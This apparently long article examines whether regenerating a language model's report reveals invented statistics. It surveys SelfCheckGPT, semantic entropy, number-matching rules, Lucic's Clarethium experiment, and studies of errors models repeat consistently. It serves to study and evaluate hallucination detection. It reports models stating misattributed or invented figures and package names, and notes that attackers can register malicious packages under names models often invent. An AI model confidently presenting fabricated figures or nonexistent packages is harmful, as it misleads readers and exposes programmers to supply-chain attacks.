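A number from the first run can be missing from the second because the model gave a different value for the same quantity or because it left the quantity out. Only a different value is evidence that the figure is unstable. A prompt for a report on small businesses leaves the model to choose among hundreds of possible statistics, so omission may well be the more common reason.

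The probability that a figure recurs is a product:

P(figure recurs) = P(topic comes up) × P(same value, if the topic comes up)

Two figures can have the same recurrence rate even though the model repeats one more consistently when its topic comes up. For example, two figures might each recur in 5 of 20 fresh runs, a rate of 25 percent. If the first figure's topic comes up in only 6 runs, the model gave the same value in 5 of those 6. The second figure's topic might come up in all 20 runs, with the model giving some other value in 15 of them.

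Bare-number matching cannot distinguish a sample that omits a figure from one that gives a different figure, and several of the more elaborate scores don't either. In the prompt-based version of SelfCheckGPT, a sample that doesn't mention cyberattack plans does not support the sentence about them, so it should get a "no", just as a sample that gives 61 percent would. The fact-level formula of Sawczyn and colleagues also treats missing and contradicted facts alike.

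Another version of SelfCheckGPT uses a classifier that sorts pairs of texts into "entailment", "contradiction" and "neutral". This version discards the neutral score and rescales the other two to sum to 1. If a sample doesn't mention the claim being checked, the classifier might give 0.96 to neutral, 0.03 to contradiction and 0.01 to entailment. The rescaled contradiction score is then 0.03 / 0.04, or 0.75, so the sample appears to contradict the claim fairly clearly.

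When the samples leave out a claim, however, that can still be evidence that it is wrong. Bouchard and colleagues compared a score that rewards a claim only when the samples support it with one that penalizes a claim only when they contradict it. The first did better in all ten combinations of model and prompts, so claims that the samples left out were apparently more likely to be wrong. But their prompts asked for the facts about one person, mountain or element, and the main facts about such a subject tend to come up every time. In an open-ended report, the omission of a statistic is probably much weaker evidence about whether it is right.

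#### Turning claims into questions

Farquhar and colleagues ran into this problem when they extended semantic entropy to longer texts. They point out that if a model regenerates a sentence of a biography, it may describe the person's family one time and their profession the next. The variation reflects the order in which the model presents its facts, and says nothing about whether it is unsure of them. Their solution fixes the topic before resampling:

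1. A language model breaks the text into separate factual claims.
2. For each claim, a language model writes six questions that the claim could answer, without giving away the specific fact.
3. The original model answers each question three times, as briefly as possible.
4. The software computes the semantic entropy of the three answers together with the original claim, and averages it over the six questions.

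A test of this method used 150 claims from 21 biographies written by GPT-4. Of these claims, 45 were found to be wrong, and the method detected them better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

In the small-firms example, the question would be "What percentage of small firms have no plan for a cyberattack?" If three fresh answers are all 43, the figure is stable and was missing from the second report only because the model wrote about something else. If the answers are 43, 38 and 61, then two of the four values (counting the original) are 43 and the other two appear once each. The entropy is then 1.04 nats, out of a maximum of 1.39 for four answers.

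In tests by Bouchard and colleagues, asking questions about claims worked less well than comparing each claim directly with full samples. The best scores based on questions had AUROCs of 0.56 to 0.65, while direct comparison gave 0.67 to 0.79. With about 25 claims per text, one question per claim and six answers to each question, the question method also needs roughly 176 extra model calls, compared with 11 for direct comparison with ten samples.

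They attribute the poor results to the many questions that had several right answers. For example, the claim "Katherine Ryan was an actor" leads to the question "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?", which a model can correctly answer with comedian, writer or presenter. Such questions were more common because the claims they used were smaller than those of Farquhar and colleagues.

Figures should be less affected by this if the question specifies the quantity completely, as in "What share of British firms with fewer than 50 employees had no plan in 2024?" The details should come from the original report. If the report doesn't give them, that is already a problem with the figure, and the reader can find it without resampling.

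Asking about a figure separately also changes the prompt, so a model that wrote 43 percent in a confidently worded paragraph may give a hedged answer or none when asked for the number directly. Farquhar and colleagues treated the uncertainty as maximal if more than half of the answers contained phrases such as "unknown" or "not available". They also included the text that came before the claim, to keep the original context. Reports often state their main figures in an opening summary, so any earlier mention of the 43 percent has to be removed from that text first, or the three answers will not be independent of it.

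### When two numbers count as equal

Every method that compares figures needs a rule for deciding whether two of them agree. Financial reporting has the same problem, because an annual report may give revenue to the nearest million in one place and to the nearest thousand in another. XBRL International's *Handling Duplicate Facts in XBRL and Inline XBRL 1.0* (2025) explains how to handle such duplicates in XBRL, a standard for labeling the numbers in financial reports so that software can read them.

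The software compares two numbers only if they describe the same thing, with matching details such as the company, period and unit. It treats each rounded number as the range of values that could round to it. For example, 2,500 rounded to the nearest hundred covers 2,450 to 2,550, and 2,000 rounded to the nearest thousand covers 1,500 to 2,500. These ranges overlap between 2,450 and 2,500, so both numbers could be roundings of the same value, and the software counts them as consistent. Two numbers with the same precision must be identical, which prevents 2,000 and 3,000 from matching merely because their ranges touch at 2,500.

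Both ideas also apply to a model's figures, but a company states how far it has rounded each number, and a model's answer usually doesn't include this information. "40 percent" may mean exactly 40 or somewhere between 35 and 45. The word "about" suggests rounding, but without it the reader has to guess.

The following made-up pairs show how particular rules change the verdict.

| First run | Second run | Digits alone | Rule | Verdict under the rule |
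|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.2 million | $1,200,000 | Different | Convert to the same unit | Same |
| 43 percent have no plan | 57 percent have a plan | Different | Convert to the same quantity | Same |
| 43 percent | About 40 percent | Different | Read 40 as rounded to the nearest ten | Same |
| 43 percent | 45 percent | Different | Allow a 5 percent difference | Same |
| 43 percent | 45 percent | Different | Allow a 1 percent difference | Different |
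| Up 20 percent since 2019 | Up 20 percent since 2023 | Same | Require the same base year | Different |
| $100 million in 2015 prices | $130 million in 2025 prices | Different | Adjust for inflation, here 30 percent | Same |
| 43 percent | 40 to 45 percent | Different | Accept a value inside the range | Same |

Khatchadourian and Franco chose a tolerance of 5 percent because it reflects accounting practice on which differences are large enough to matter. They mention that SEC-QA, a test of financial question answering, allows only 1 percent. They give $1.05 million instead of $1.00 million as an example of an unacceptable change, but that difference is exactly 5 percent, so a rule that flags only differences above 5 percent would not flag it.

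A relative tolerance also works badly for some kinds of number. A 5 percent tolerance would treat 1901 and 1998 as the same year, because 5 percent of 1998 is almost 100. It has no effect on small counts, since even 3 and 4 differ by a third. Years and small counts should match exactly. For percentages, the reader has to decide whether to measure the relative difference or the difference in percentage points. Growth rates of 2 percent and 3 percent are only one point apart, but the second is 50 percent larger.

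If any value inside a range counts as a match, "between 10 and 90 percent" would agree with nearly every answer, so a sensible rule also limits how wide a range can be. Semantic entropy uses a stricter test, which groups two answers together only if each implies the other. "43 percent" implies "between 40 and 45 percent", but the range doesn't imply the exact figure, so the two go into separate groups. A full date and the year alone can end up in separate groups for the same reason. For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues used a looser test, under which two answers match if at least one implies the other and neither contradicts the other.

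Loose matching rules cause problems when there are more than two answers, because semantic entropy relies on sameness being transitive (if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C). With a 5 percent tolerance, 43 matches 45 and 45 matches 47, but 43 does not match 47. The grouping procedure compares each new answer with the first member of each existing group, so the result depends on the order of the answers. If 45 comes first, all three go in one group and the entropy is 0. If 43 comes first, 47 is in a group by itself and the entropy is 0.64 nats. XBRL avoids this by requiring all the intervals in a set to overlap, and a reader can do something similar by requiring the lowest and highest values in a group to match each other.

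The rule for deciding which answers match can affect the result as much as the answers do. Suppose ten runs give 43 percent four times, 45 percent three times, "about 40 percent" twice and 61 percent once. With exact matching, the semantic entropy is 1.28 nats. A 5 percent tolerance merges 43 and 45 and lowers the entropy to 0.80. Counting "about 40" as a rounded version of the same value lowers it to 0.33. Anyone who picks the rule after seeing the answers can make the figure look stable or unstable, so the rule has to be chosen before the first rerun.

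## What happens when a report full of statistics is regenerated

Most of the tests described so far used short answers or biographies. In *Most AI Numbers Are Fabricated* (2026), Lovro Lucic regenerated whole analytical reports, which are closer to the small-firms report, and counted how many of their numbers reappeared. Lucic published the experiment on Clarethium, a website for Lucic's experiments on AI that its *About* page describes as "Not an institution, not academia". The experiment dates from March 2026 and is the work of one practitioner. Lucic published much of the data with it and says that nobody else has replicated it.

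### How the experiment worked

Lucic had Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small Google model, write about each of 20 topics three times. The topics included hiring, clinical trial design and incident response, and the main prompt asked for structured, specific output. Lucic also ran a minimal prompt ("analyze this topic") twice on five of the topics, for a total of 70 documents.

The second part compared the same Gemini model with Gemini 3 Flash and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast on 10 of the topics. According to Clarethium's *Method*, each of the three models produced 30 reports. But the first model's results in Clarethium's *Analysis* come from the original 20-topic run, so the comparison doesn't use the same topics for every model.

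A script extracted the percentages, dollar amounts and whole-number counts from each report. A figure counted as stable only if it appeared in all three versions, whatever it measured in each. For each topic, Lucic divided the number of unstable figures by the number of distinct figures across the three versions, then averaged these fractions over the topics that had any figures.

| Model | Topics | Percentages that changed | All numbers that changed |
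|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 20 | 100% | 93.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 100% | 95.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10 | 76.8% | 85.8% |

Lucic's headline finding that 77 to 100 percent of numbers changed applies only to percentages. With dollar amounts and counts included, the range is 86 to 95 percent. No percentage appeared in all three versions of any topic on either Gemini model, and the minimal prompt gave the same result.

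These rates are based on few numbers. Clarethium reports an average of about three numerical claims per document, which would be about 180 in the 60 main reports from the first model. The data file labels the same average "per topic", which would make the total nearer 60. Some topics, including API design, produced no percentages. A topic with one percentage counts as much in the average rate as a topic with ten, and its own rate can only be 0 or 100 percent.

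The rule for stability is also strict, since a percentage counts as stable only if it appears in every report. Suppose the first report contains the percentages 43, 29 and 10, the second contains 43, 61 and 10, and the third contains 43, 29 and 85. Of the five distinct values, only 43 appears in all three reports, so the script would record that 80 percent changed, even though the first report shares two of its three percentages with each of the others.

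If every number has the same probability r of appearing in any one report, the share that counts as changed is about

1 − r³ / (1 − (1 − r)³)

Here r³ is the probability that a number appears in all three reports, and 1 − (1 − r)³ is the probability that it appears in at least one. With r = 0.6, the share is 77 percent, almost exactly the Grok result. On that assumption, someone who regenerated a Grok report once would find about 40 percent of its percentages missing from the second version, rather than 77 percent. In practice, some numbers are more likely to recur than others, so this conversion is rough. It makes the Gemini results look only slightly better, because even r = 0.2 gives 98 percent.

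### Does a changed number have to be invented?

Lucic's "fabrication rate" also counts statistics that another version of the report left out, and the versions apparently differed a lot in content. The average overlap between their section headings was zero, although some headings may have covered the same subject in different words.

The best evidence on this point comes from an experiment that gave the models the correct statistics. In *Provenance Before Prose*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) provided two models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with records of results that other software had computed. Some records came from brain scans of people with and without obesity, and others from clinical trials. The models then wrote several reports from the same record. To compare the numbers in the reports, they used Jaccard overlap, the number of items two sets share divided by the number of distinct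 items in the two sets combined. They counted numbers within 5 percent of each other as the same.

When the models wrote freely, the overlap was 32.3 percent for the brain-scan reports and 74.7 percent for the trial reports, which were short and had few numbers to choose from. With an instruction to stay faithful to the record, the overlap for the brain-scan reports fell to 26.0 percent.

Fan and colleagues then separated the choice of numbers from the writing. In one version, the model chose which findings to report and software wrote them into fixed sentences. This raised the overlap for the brain-scan reports to 61.1 percent. When software chose the findings as well, and the model wrote only the connecting text, the overlap reached 98.5 percent. So a large part of the variation came from the model's choice of what to report.

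Lucic's method would have classed most of the numbers in the freely written brain-scan reports as fabricated, even though the models had real statistics to draw on and an automatic check for numbers missing from the record raised an average of only 0.55 flags per report. If two reports typically overlap by 32.3 percent and every number is equally likely to appear, each number appears in about 49 percent of reports. The formula above then gives a "fabrication rate" of about 87 percent, well within Lucic's range. In the freely written trial reports, Fan and colleagues put harmful fabrication of results at about 5.9 percent, far below the share of numbers that failed to recur.

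This shows that a high rate of change should be expected from an open-ended report even when its numbers are sound. Lucic's numbers may still have been ungrounded, since the models that produced them had no source to work from.

Reports based on web searches vary even more in what they cover. Pykälä and Kaski (2026), in *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, gave the same cybersecurity prompt ten times to Google's Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes long reports with citations. The reports had a median length of 5,292 words. The median overlap between pairs of reports was 12 percent for names, such as companies, products and hacking groups, and just over 1 percent for cited web addresses.

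An overlap of 12 percent between two reports of similar size means that a name in one has roughly a 21 percent chance of appearing in the other. A statistic about a product that comes up in only a fifth of reports can recur in at most a fifth of them, however reliably the system reports its value. Countries and known hacking groups recurred most, while security products and techniques hardly recurred at all. Pykälä and Kaski studied one system and one prompt, and they couldn't tell how much of the variation came from the search results and how much from the writing.

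#### How many changed numbers were real?

Lucic reports that about 46 percent of the unstable numbers "coincidentally match real sources". This figure comes from a smaller experiment in which the models wrote reports on remote work, internal communication and AI-assisted development, nine with a source document in the prompt and nine without one. A script then searched the source for each number.

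According to Clarethium's *Receipts* for that experiment, 45 percent of the numbers in the nine reports written without the source appeared in the source anyway, compared with 91 percent when the model had it, a difference of 46 percentage points. The 45 percent covers both stable and unstable numbers, and the summary gives no separate rate for unstable ones, so it is unclear whether the 46 percent in the main article is a separate result or this difference described another way.

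The match rate doesn't measure how many figures were true. The source documents are short lists of statistics, and a number counts as a match if it appears anywhere in them. If a report said that 40 percent of managers distrust remote work, the figure would match a source saying that 40 percent of employees want more of it. But the lists summarize well-known reports by organizations such as Gallup and Microsoft, so a model may have learned some of these statistics in training. The experiment can't distinguish statistics the model learned from coincidental matches. Lucic accepts that the "fabrication rate" measures "unverifiability, not wrongness", which is a much weaker claim than the one in the article's title.

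#### The temperature

Clarethium's *Method* argues that a model retrieving something it knows should give nearly the same answer each time at temperature 0. The notes give the temperature as 0.0 "for most runs" and refer the reader to the code, but they don't list the exceptions.

If the temperature really was 0, it is surprising that no headings matched. The 1,000 replies about Richard Feynman at that setting all began identically, so at least some of the opening headings in Lucic's reports should have matched too, unless the script failed to recognize them.

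Results can still differ widely at temperature 0, though. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals (2026)* describes 120 test runs of AI agents on programming tasks, with ten runs for each combination of model, software and temperature. Success rates varied as much between runs at temperature 0 as at higher temperatures, and sometimes more. But an agent takes many steps and reacts to the results of each, so a small early difference has more chances to grow than in a single report.

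The temperature setting affects what the experiment measured. If it was 0, many of the changed numbers may have been the most probable ones given the text before them. They may have differed only because the model had earlier chosen differently between almost equally probable tokens, which changed that text.

### Round numbers that recur by chance

About 24 percent of the percentages in Grok's reports appeared in all three versions. Clarethium attributes most of these to round numbers that the model reused for different claims. For example, "70%" appeared in three versions of one report, first for revenue concentration, then for how often something stalls, and then for staff allocation.

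Such coincidences are common when reports contain many round percentages. Suppose a model only uses the 20 multiples of five from 5 to 100, and each report contains 10 of them at random. A value in the first report has a 1/2 chance of appearing in the second and the same chance of appearing in the third. It therefore appears in both a quarter of the time, even though the model hasn't recalled anything.

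Lucic's scoring gives a lower rate in this example because it divides by all the distinct values in the three reports. On average, 2.5 values (20 × 1/8) appear in all three reports and 17.5 (20 × 7/8) appear in at least one, so 14 percent count as stable.

The rate of chance recurrence depends heavily on how many percentages each report contains. If each report contained 3 of the 20 values instead of 10, a value in the first report would appear in both others only about 2 percent of the time. This might help explain why percentages recurred on Grok and not on the Gemini models. In a related experiment, apparently also on Grok, the structured prompt produced 32.8 numerical claims per thousand words, while the first Gemini model averaged about three per document. Grok may have repeated more percentages because it wrote more of them, rather than because it had learned more facts. Chance recurrence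 is higher still if a model writes some round numbers more often than others.

Lucic estimates that 34 percent of the percentages would have recurred if the versions had been independent. The actual rate was 24 percent, and Lucic concludes from this that the test works "better than chance". The comparison doesn't support that conclusion, because any figures the model recalled and repeated should have pushed the rate above the 34 percent expected from coincidence alone. The lower rate suggests that the estimate was too high, or that the model varied its round numbers more than random choice would. It isn't evidence that recurring percentages were more likely to be grounded than the rest.

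The estimate is also hard to check. The published account doesn't explain how Lucic arrived at the estimate, and in the simple model with 20 equally likely values, each report would need to contain about 14 of them to produce 34 percent under Lucic's scoring. Clarethium tells readers to verify the point about round numbers by looking at the Grok reports in the data file, but according to Clarethium's *Receipts*, that file contains only the 70 documents from the first Gemini model. The method notes describe the code that extracts the numbers as unpublished, but the newer-looking overview lists it among the files.

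### Checking figures against their named sources

Lucic also checked 23 claims that credited a statistic to a named organization, such as McKinsey, Gallup or Gartner, against what the organization had published. The claims came from one model's reports on eight topics. Only two were correct: Gartner's estimate that poor data quality costs $15 million, and the Standish Group's finding that 29 percent of projects succeed. Clarethium says both are among the most widely cited statistics in their fields.

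The other 21 mostly combined real material in the wrong way. Lucic identified five kinds of error:

| Error | What the model wrote | What Lucic found |
|---|---|---|
| A real number attached to a different claim | McKinsey found that 45 percent of firms had disruptions lasting more than a month | McKinsey's 45 percent concerns the effect on profits over a decade |
| A calculation presented as a finding | Gallup reports 15 percent higher burnout | Gallup gave stress levels of 45 and 39 percent, and 45 is about 15 percent more than 39 |
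| Plausible parts put together | A BCG analysis covered 1,500 firms | BCG studied 150 |
| A real statistic credited to the wrong source | According to McKinsey, 85 percent of analytics projects fail | The statistic is Gartner's |
| A real statistic applied to the wrong group | A Standish Group result is about migration projects | The result covers all IT projects |

(Lucic describes the last error as applying data to a broader scope than the original, but in the example the model made the scope narrower.)

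These errors are hard to classify as either grounded or fabricated. In the McKinsey example, the model may well have learned the 45 percent and McKinsey's name together, but nothing it learned connects them to disruptions lasting a month. A reader who searches for "McKinsey 45%" could find a real publication and wrongly conclude that the claim is sound. The reader has to check the whole statement, including the source, the number and what the number measures.

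A model can put the right numbers in a wrong statement even when it has been given the evidence. Fan and colleagues had people check 120 freely written trial reports. Of the 117 that gave a clear direction for the result, 14 reversed it, reporting a decrease as an increase or the other way round. One of these 14 took every number from the evidence and got a perfect score from FActScore, an automatic method that checks individual facts against a source. Comparing numbers between runs would also miss this error if the numbers stayed the same.

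The score of 2 out of 23 is strict because a claim counted only if both the figure and its attribution were right. Without the name McKinsey, the claim about analytics projects would match something Gartner published. The sample is also small, so even if Lucic had drawn the claims at random, the result would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2 to 27 percent. Statistics attributed to a named source may also differ from the unattributed percentages that fill much of a typical report.

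More importantly for resampling, Lucic doesn't report which of the 23 claims recurred when the model rewrote the reports, and the published files don't include the underlying data. If the two correct statistics had recurred in every version and the other 21 had changed, that would be good evidence that resampling can find bad figures. If many of the wrong ones had also recurred, that would be a reason to distrust the method. The check shows that false attributions were common in this sample, but not whether regeneration would have exposed them.

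### Number matching compared with SelfCheckGPT

Lucic then compared number matching with the prompt-based version of SelfCheckGPT, in which a language model judges whether other samples support each sentence. The comparison used 30 documents on three topics. Each topic had five versions generated with a source document in the prompt and five generated without one.

| Method | With a source | Without a source |
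|---|---|---|
| Number matching, share of numbers that were unstable | 6.7% | 71.6% |
| SelfCheckGPT, suspicion score from 0 to 1 | 0.082 | 0.691 |

On all three topics, both methods gave much higher values without a source. Clarethium concludes that they detect the same signal and that number matching takes far less computation. Number matching needs no further model calls once the reports exist, whereas SelfCheckGPT needed about 360 calls for six documents, enough to compare 15 sentences in each document with four other versions.

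The similarity between the two columns of scores means little because the columns are on different scales. One is a share of numbers, and the other is an average over sentences, most of which may contain no number. The comparison also tests only whether both methods detect a large difference between two sets of documents, not whether they flag the same claims.

Fan and colleagues scored reports from 30 clinical trials with SelfCheckGPT, which measures agreement between samples, and FActScore, which measures support from a source. They present both scores so that higher is better. The reports in which software fixed the findings had the best SelfCheckGPT score of seven methods, 0.974, and the worst FActScore, 0.552. Their FActScore was low partly because the metric rejected some correct reports, including one that gave the numbers for a rise, from 2.77 to 5.76, but didn't state its direction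 in the source's words. Fan and colleagues therefore call reproducibility "one-sided evidence", which can't show that a report is correct.

### When the prompt fixes which statistics to report

The choice of content matters much less if the prompt specifies which statistics to include. *StatGPT* (Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this kind by economists at the International Monetary Fund. They asked ChatGPT for the growth rates of the G7 countries from 2018 to 2025, taken from the latest issue of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook*. A complete answer has 56 values, for seven countries over eight years, and every run should contain the same 56.

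Conversable Economist's *StatGPT* (2026), a blog post about the paper, gives the results:

| How they entered the prompt | Runs | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatedly in one conversation | 10 | 34% |
| In a new conversation each time | 10 | 17% |
| Repeatedly in one conversation, with the publication loaded | 5 | 14% |

The percentages presumably refer to individual values, since 34 percent of ten tables isn't a whole number. The middle row is the closest to resampling. In the top row, the model could copy values from its earlier tables, so the higher accuracy there may be mostly due to a good first table.

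Tebrake and colleagues describe the wrong values as dangerously "reasonable". A growth rate of 1.9 percent looks as plausible as 2.3 percent, so a reader couldn't spot the errors. Resampling would have helped if the wrong values differed between conversations, but not if the model gave the same wrong rate for the same country and year each time. The accuracy rates alone don't show which happened.

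## How often models repeat the same wrong answer

The best data on how often models repeat a wrong answer comes from short factual questions, which are much easier to grade than the statistics in a report.

### Errors that repeat in all fifteen samples

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, researchers asked open models trivia questions from TriviaQA and science questions from SciQ. When a model's greedy answer, the one it gives at temperature 0, was wrong, they drew 15 more answers at temperature 0.5. They counted the error as self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the greedy answer, and as inconsistent otherwise. Two answers meant the same if each implied the other, as in semantic entropy.

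Requiring all 15 samples to match makes this test strict. If a model gives the same wrong answer 95 percent of the time, all 15 samples match in only about 46 percent of cases (0.95¹⁵), so the test would count more than half of such errors as inconsistent. A reader who reran the prompt twice would see the wrong answer both times in about 90 percent of cases.

A low temperature makes a model more likely to repeat the same answer. Suppose a wrong answer is a single token with a probability of 0.9 at temperature 1, and the only alternative has a probability of 0.1. At temperature 0.5, the wrong answer's probability rises to about 0.99, and the chance that 15 samples all give that answer rises from 21 to 83 percent.

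The researchers counted both kinds of error in nine models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters (the values a model learns in training). Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

A larger model therefore makes fewer errors, but a larger share of them repeat. As a hypothetical example, a small model might make 300 inconsistent and 100 self-consistent errors on a set of questions, and a larger one 100 of each. The larger model makes half as many errors, but resampling can't expose 50 percent of them, compared with 25 percent for the small model.

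### How detectors score on repeated errors

The researchers then tested several detectors on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC across the eight combinations of model and question set.

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy of ten samples | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Average log-probability of the answer's tokens | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
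| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal state | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

An AUROC below 0.5 means that wrong answers tend to look less suspect than right ones. This can happen because models sometimes vary on questions they get right, whereas a self-consistent error by definition doesn't vary. Suppose a model answers ten questions correctly, repeating seven of the answers in every sample and varying on the other three. A self-consistent error has an entropy of zero, so it ties with the seven and looks less suspect than the three. A tie counts as half a win, so the AUROC is (7 × 0.5 + 3 × 0) / 10 = 0.35, close to the lowest score in the table.

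If the model had repeated all ten right answers every time, every pair would tie and the AUROC would be exactly 0.5. It could be slightly higher if the ten samples used for the entropy came from a separate draw in which a few of the errors varied.

The poor result for semantic entropy follows almost directly from the definition of these errors. The other detectors in the table give more informative results because they don't compare samples, yet they also did worse on self-consistent errors. The model's internal state seems to look more like its state for a right answer when the error is one it repeats. The classifier still did fairly well, but it needs access to that internal state and a set of answers already marked right or wrong, which chat product users don't have.

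### Errors that repeat in two answers out of three

*The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A and colleagues, 2026) used a looser definition of a repeated error. The study tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on questions from TriviaQA and two similar sets, HotpotQA and PopQA. Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B write one token after another. LLaDA 8B and Dream 7B are diffusion models, which start from a blanked-out answer and fill it in over many steps. Each model answered every question three times with different seeds, and a question counted as an error only if none of the three answers contained the correct one.

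In one study, an error is a "Ghost" if at least two of a model's three answers to a prompt match, and "Flickering" if all three differ. When asked what sport Masahito Noto plays, LLaDA answered baseball three times, but Noto plays football. When asked who composed "The Mission", it answered "various", James Horner and The Doors, but the composer was Ennio Morricone. A reader who reran both prompts twice would rightly distrust the answers about the composer, but would see no disagreement to cast doubt on baseball.

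The share of errors that were Ghosts depended heavily on the rule for deciding whether two answers match. Each range in the table covers the three question sets.

| Model | Ghosts, if matching answers share enough words | Ghosts, if matching answers imply each other |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59–77% | 23–42% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62–67% | 37–56% |
| LLaDA 8B | 65–77% | 20–44% |
| Dream 7B | 16–30% | 7–20% |

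Under the looser rule, two answers match if at least half of their distinct words appear in both. This rule can wrongly match answers that give different figures. For example, "43 percent of firms" and "61 percent of firms" share three of their five distinct words, so they would count as the same answer.

The stricter rule, which semantic entropy also uses, separates those two, but it can also separate answers that differ only in how much detail they give. The looser rule probably counts too many repeated errors and the stricter one too few. Switching rules moved 15 to 47 percent of errors into the other group, depending on the model and question set.

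A statement such as "77 percent of errors repeat" is incomplete without the matching rule, the questions and the number of samples. Comparisons between models depend somewhat less on the matching rule, since Dream had the lowest share of repeated errors under both rules. But on PopQA, the share was 65 percent for both LLaDA and Llama under the looser rule, compared with 20 percent for LLaDA and 56 percent for Llama under the stricter one.

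Some Ghosts are also less misleading than the baseball answer. In one example, the "wrong answer" Llama repeats is that several cathedrals have that name and it can't tell which one the question refers to.

The mix of errors also affects how good a detector appears to be. Darshan and colleagues show that if both kinds of error are compared with the same right answers, the overall AUROC is a weighted average:

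AUROC = g × AUROC(Ghost) + (1 − g) × AUROC(Flickering)

Here g is the share of errors that are Ghosts. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.45 on repeated errors and 0.89 on the rest. Its overall AUROC would be 0.78 on a model that repeats a quarter of its errors (g = 0.25) and 0.67 on a model that repeats half of them (g = 0.5). The detector would look worse on the second model even though its performance on each kind of error was the same.

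### A circular result and three attempts to avoid it

In their first test, Darshan and colleagues used the disagreement among the three answers as a suspicion score. It separated Flickering errors from right answers with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.96, but its AUROC for separating Ghosts from right answers was only 0.34 to 0.55.

They acknowledge that this result is partly circular, because they sorted the errors by how well the answers agreed and then tested a detector that also measures agreement. The two measures had a correlation of −0.94 to −1.00, so the detector was almost bound to do badly on Ghosts. The same objection applies to the semantic entropy scores in *Too Consistent to Detect*.

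To get around the problem, they kept the two groups of errors fixed and changed the detector. One version compared the words in the full responses, and another compared their meanings using an embedding model. Flickering errors were still easier to detect in all 12 combinations of model and question set. Their AUROC was higher by 0.13 to 0.29 with the words and by 0.08 to 0.26 with the embeddings. Both versions measure variation among the same three responses, though, so they are only partly independent of the sorting.

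The researchers also drew 18 answers from LLaDA for each of 150 questions, sorted the errors using nine of the answers and scored them using the other nine. Over 50 random splits, the average gap measured with words was 0.31 on TriviaQA, 0.14 on HotpotQA and 0.07 on PopQA. Measured with embeddings, the gap on PopQA was only 0.02. Using separate samples rules out one lucky draw as the explanation, but it doesn't entirely remove the circularity, because a model that repeats an answer in one set of nine will tend to repeat it in the other.

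In the most independent test, Darshan and colleagues examined single answers instead of comparing samples. A diffusion model fills in its answer over many steps, so they could train a classifier on how early and how confidently the model settled on each part. Flickering errors were again easier to detect in all six combinations, and the gap was statistically significant in four. The classifier's AUROC on Ghosts was 0.60 to 0.79, so repeated errors leave some trace. But this method works only for diffusion models, and most widely used chat models write token by token.

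For someone checking a figure by resampling, the circularity matters less than how common repeated errors are. A repeated error will pass the check whether or not another detector could have caught it.

### Invented package names

Researchers have also tested whether models repeat invented package names when they write code. Packages are ready-made software that programmers download by name from public registries. A package name that isn't in the registry is wrong, and nobody has to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. Repetition creates a security risk, because an attacker can register malicious software under a name that a model often invents.

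Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, randomly picked 500 prompts that had produced an invented package name and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back in all ten runs for 43 percent of the prompts and in none for 39 percent. It came back more than once for 58 percent, which leaves about 15 percent where it recurred two to nine times and 3 percent where it recurred once. The test used GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 and two small open models, and all four showed the same split between names that always returned and names that never did.

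Based on these numbers, a single rerun would repeat the invented name in roughly 46 to 57 percent of cases, so it would expose about half of the invented names. Nine more reruns would expose only a few others.

The 43 percent comes from prompts that had already produced an invented name in a first run. A name that a model produces every time is more likely to appear in that run than one it produces once in 20 runs, so the figure overstates the share of stable names among all those a model could invent. But it is the relevant rate for a reader, who also starts with something that has already appeared in one output.

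Spracklen and colleagues also restricted the models to their more probable tokens, which slightly raised the rate of invented names. This suggests that an invented name is often the model's most probable choice.

Newer models still invent package names. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five models in April 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Between 3.6 and 5.0 percent of the packages they mentioned did not exist, about the same as for the best commercial models of 2024. Churilov ran each prompt once on each model, so the results don't show whether a model would invent the same names again.

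A package name that is missing from a registry isn't necessarily fabricated. Churilov lowered the fabrication rates from earlier versions of the paper by about a fifth, partly because some names counted as invented were correct names for modules inside real packages. At least 23 other names had belonged to malicious packages that the registries later removed, so a model could have learned them from its training data.

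### Numerical answers and newer models

These studies provide only indirect evidence about invented statistics. The two that separated repeated errors from varying ones used open models, mostly small and now old, and asked questions with short answers, few of them numbers. The findings on package names don't involve numbers either.

The best evidence on numbers comes from mathematics. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, drew eight answers per problem from two Qwen3 models, with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters. Users can switch these models' intermediate reasoning on or off, which makes it possible to compare a model with itself. For each problem, Althoubi calculated the probability that two randomly chosen wrong answers were the same:

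C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Here n is the number of wrong answers and nₐ is the number of times the wrong answer a appears. If the five wrong answers out of eight are 42, 42, 42, 17 and 60, then C = (3 × 2) / (5 × 4) = 0.3.

| Problem set | Form of the answer | C, reasoning off | C, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | Whole number from 0 to 999 | 0.10–0.14 | 0.19–0.26 |
| AMC | Open-ended mathematics | 0.16–0.22 | 0.25–0.59 |
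| MATH-500 | Open-ended mathematics | 0.30–0.38 | 0.49–0.51 |
| GPQA Diamond | One of four options | 0.61–0.65 | 0.74–0.77 |
| MMLU-Pro | One of ten options | 0.59–0.60 | 0.75–0.77 |

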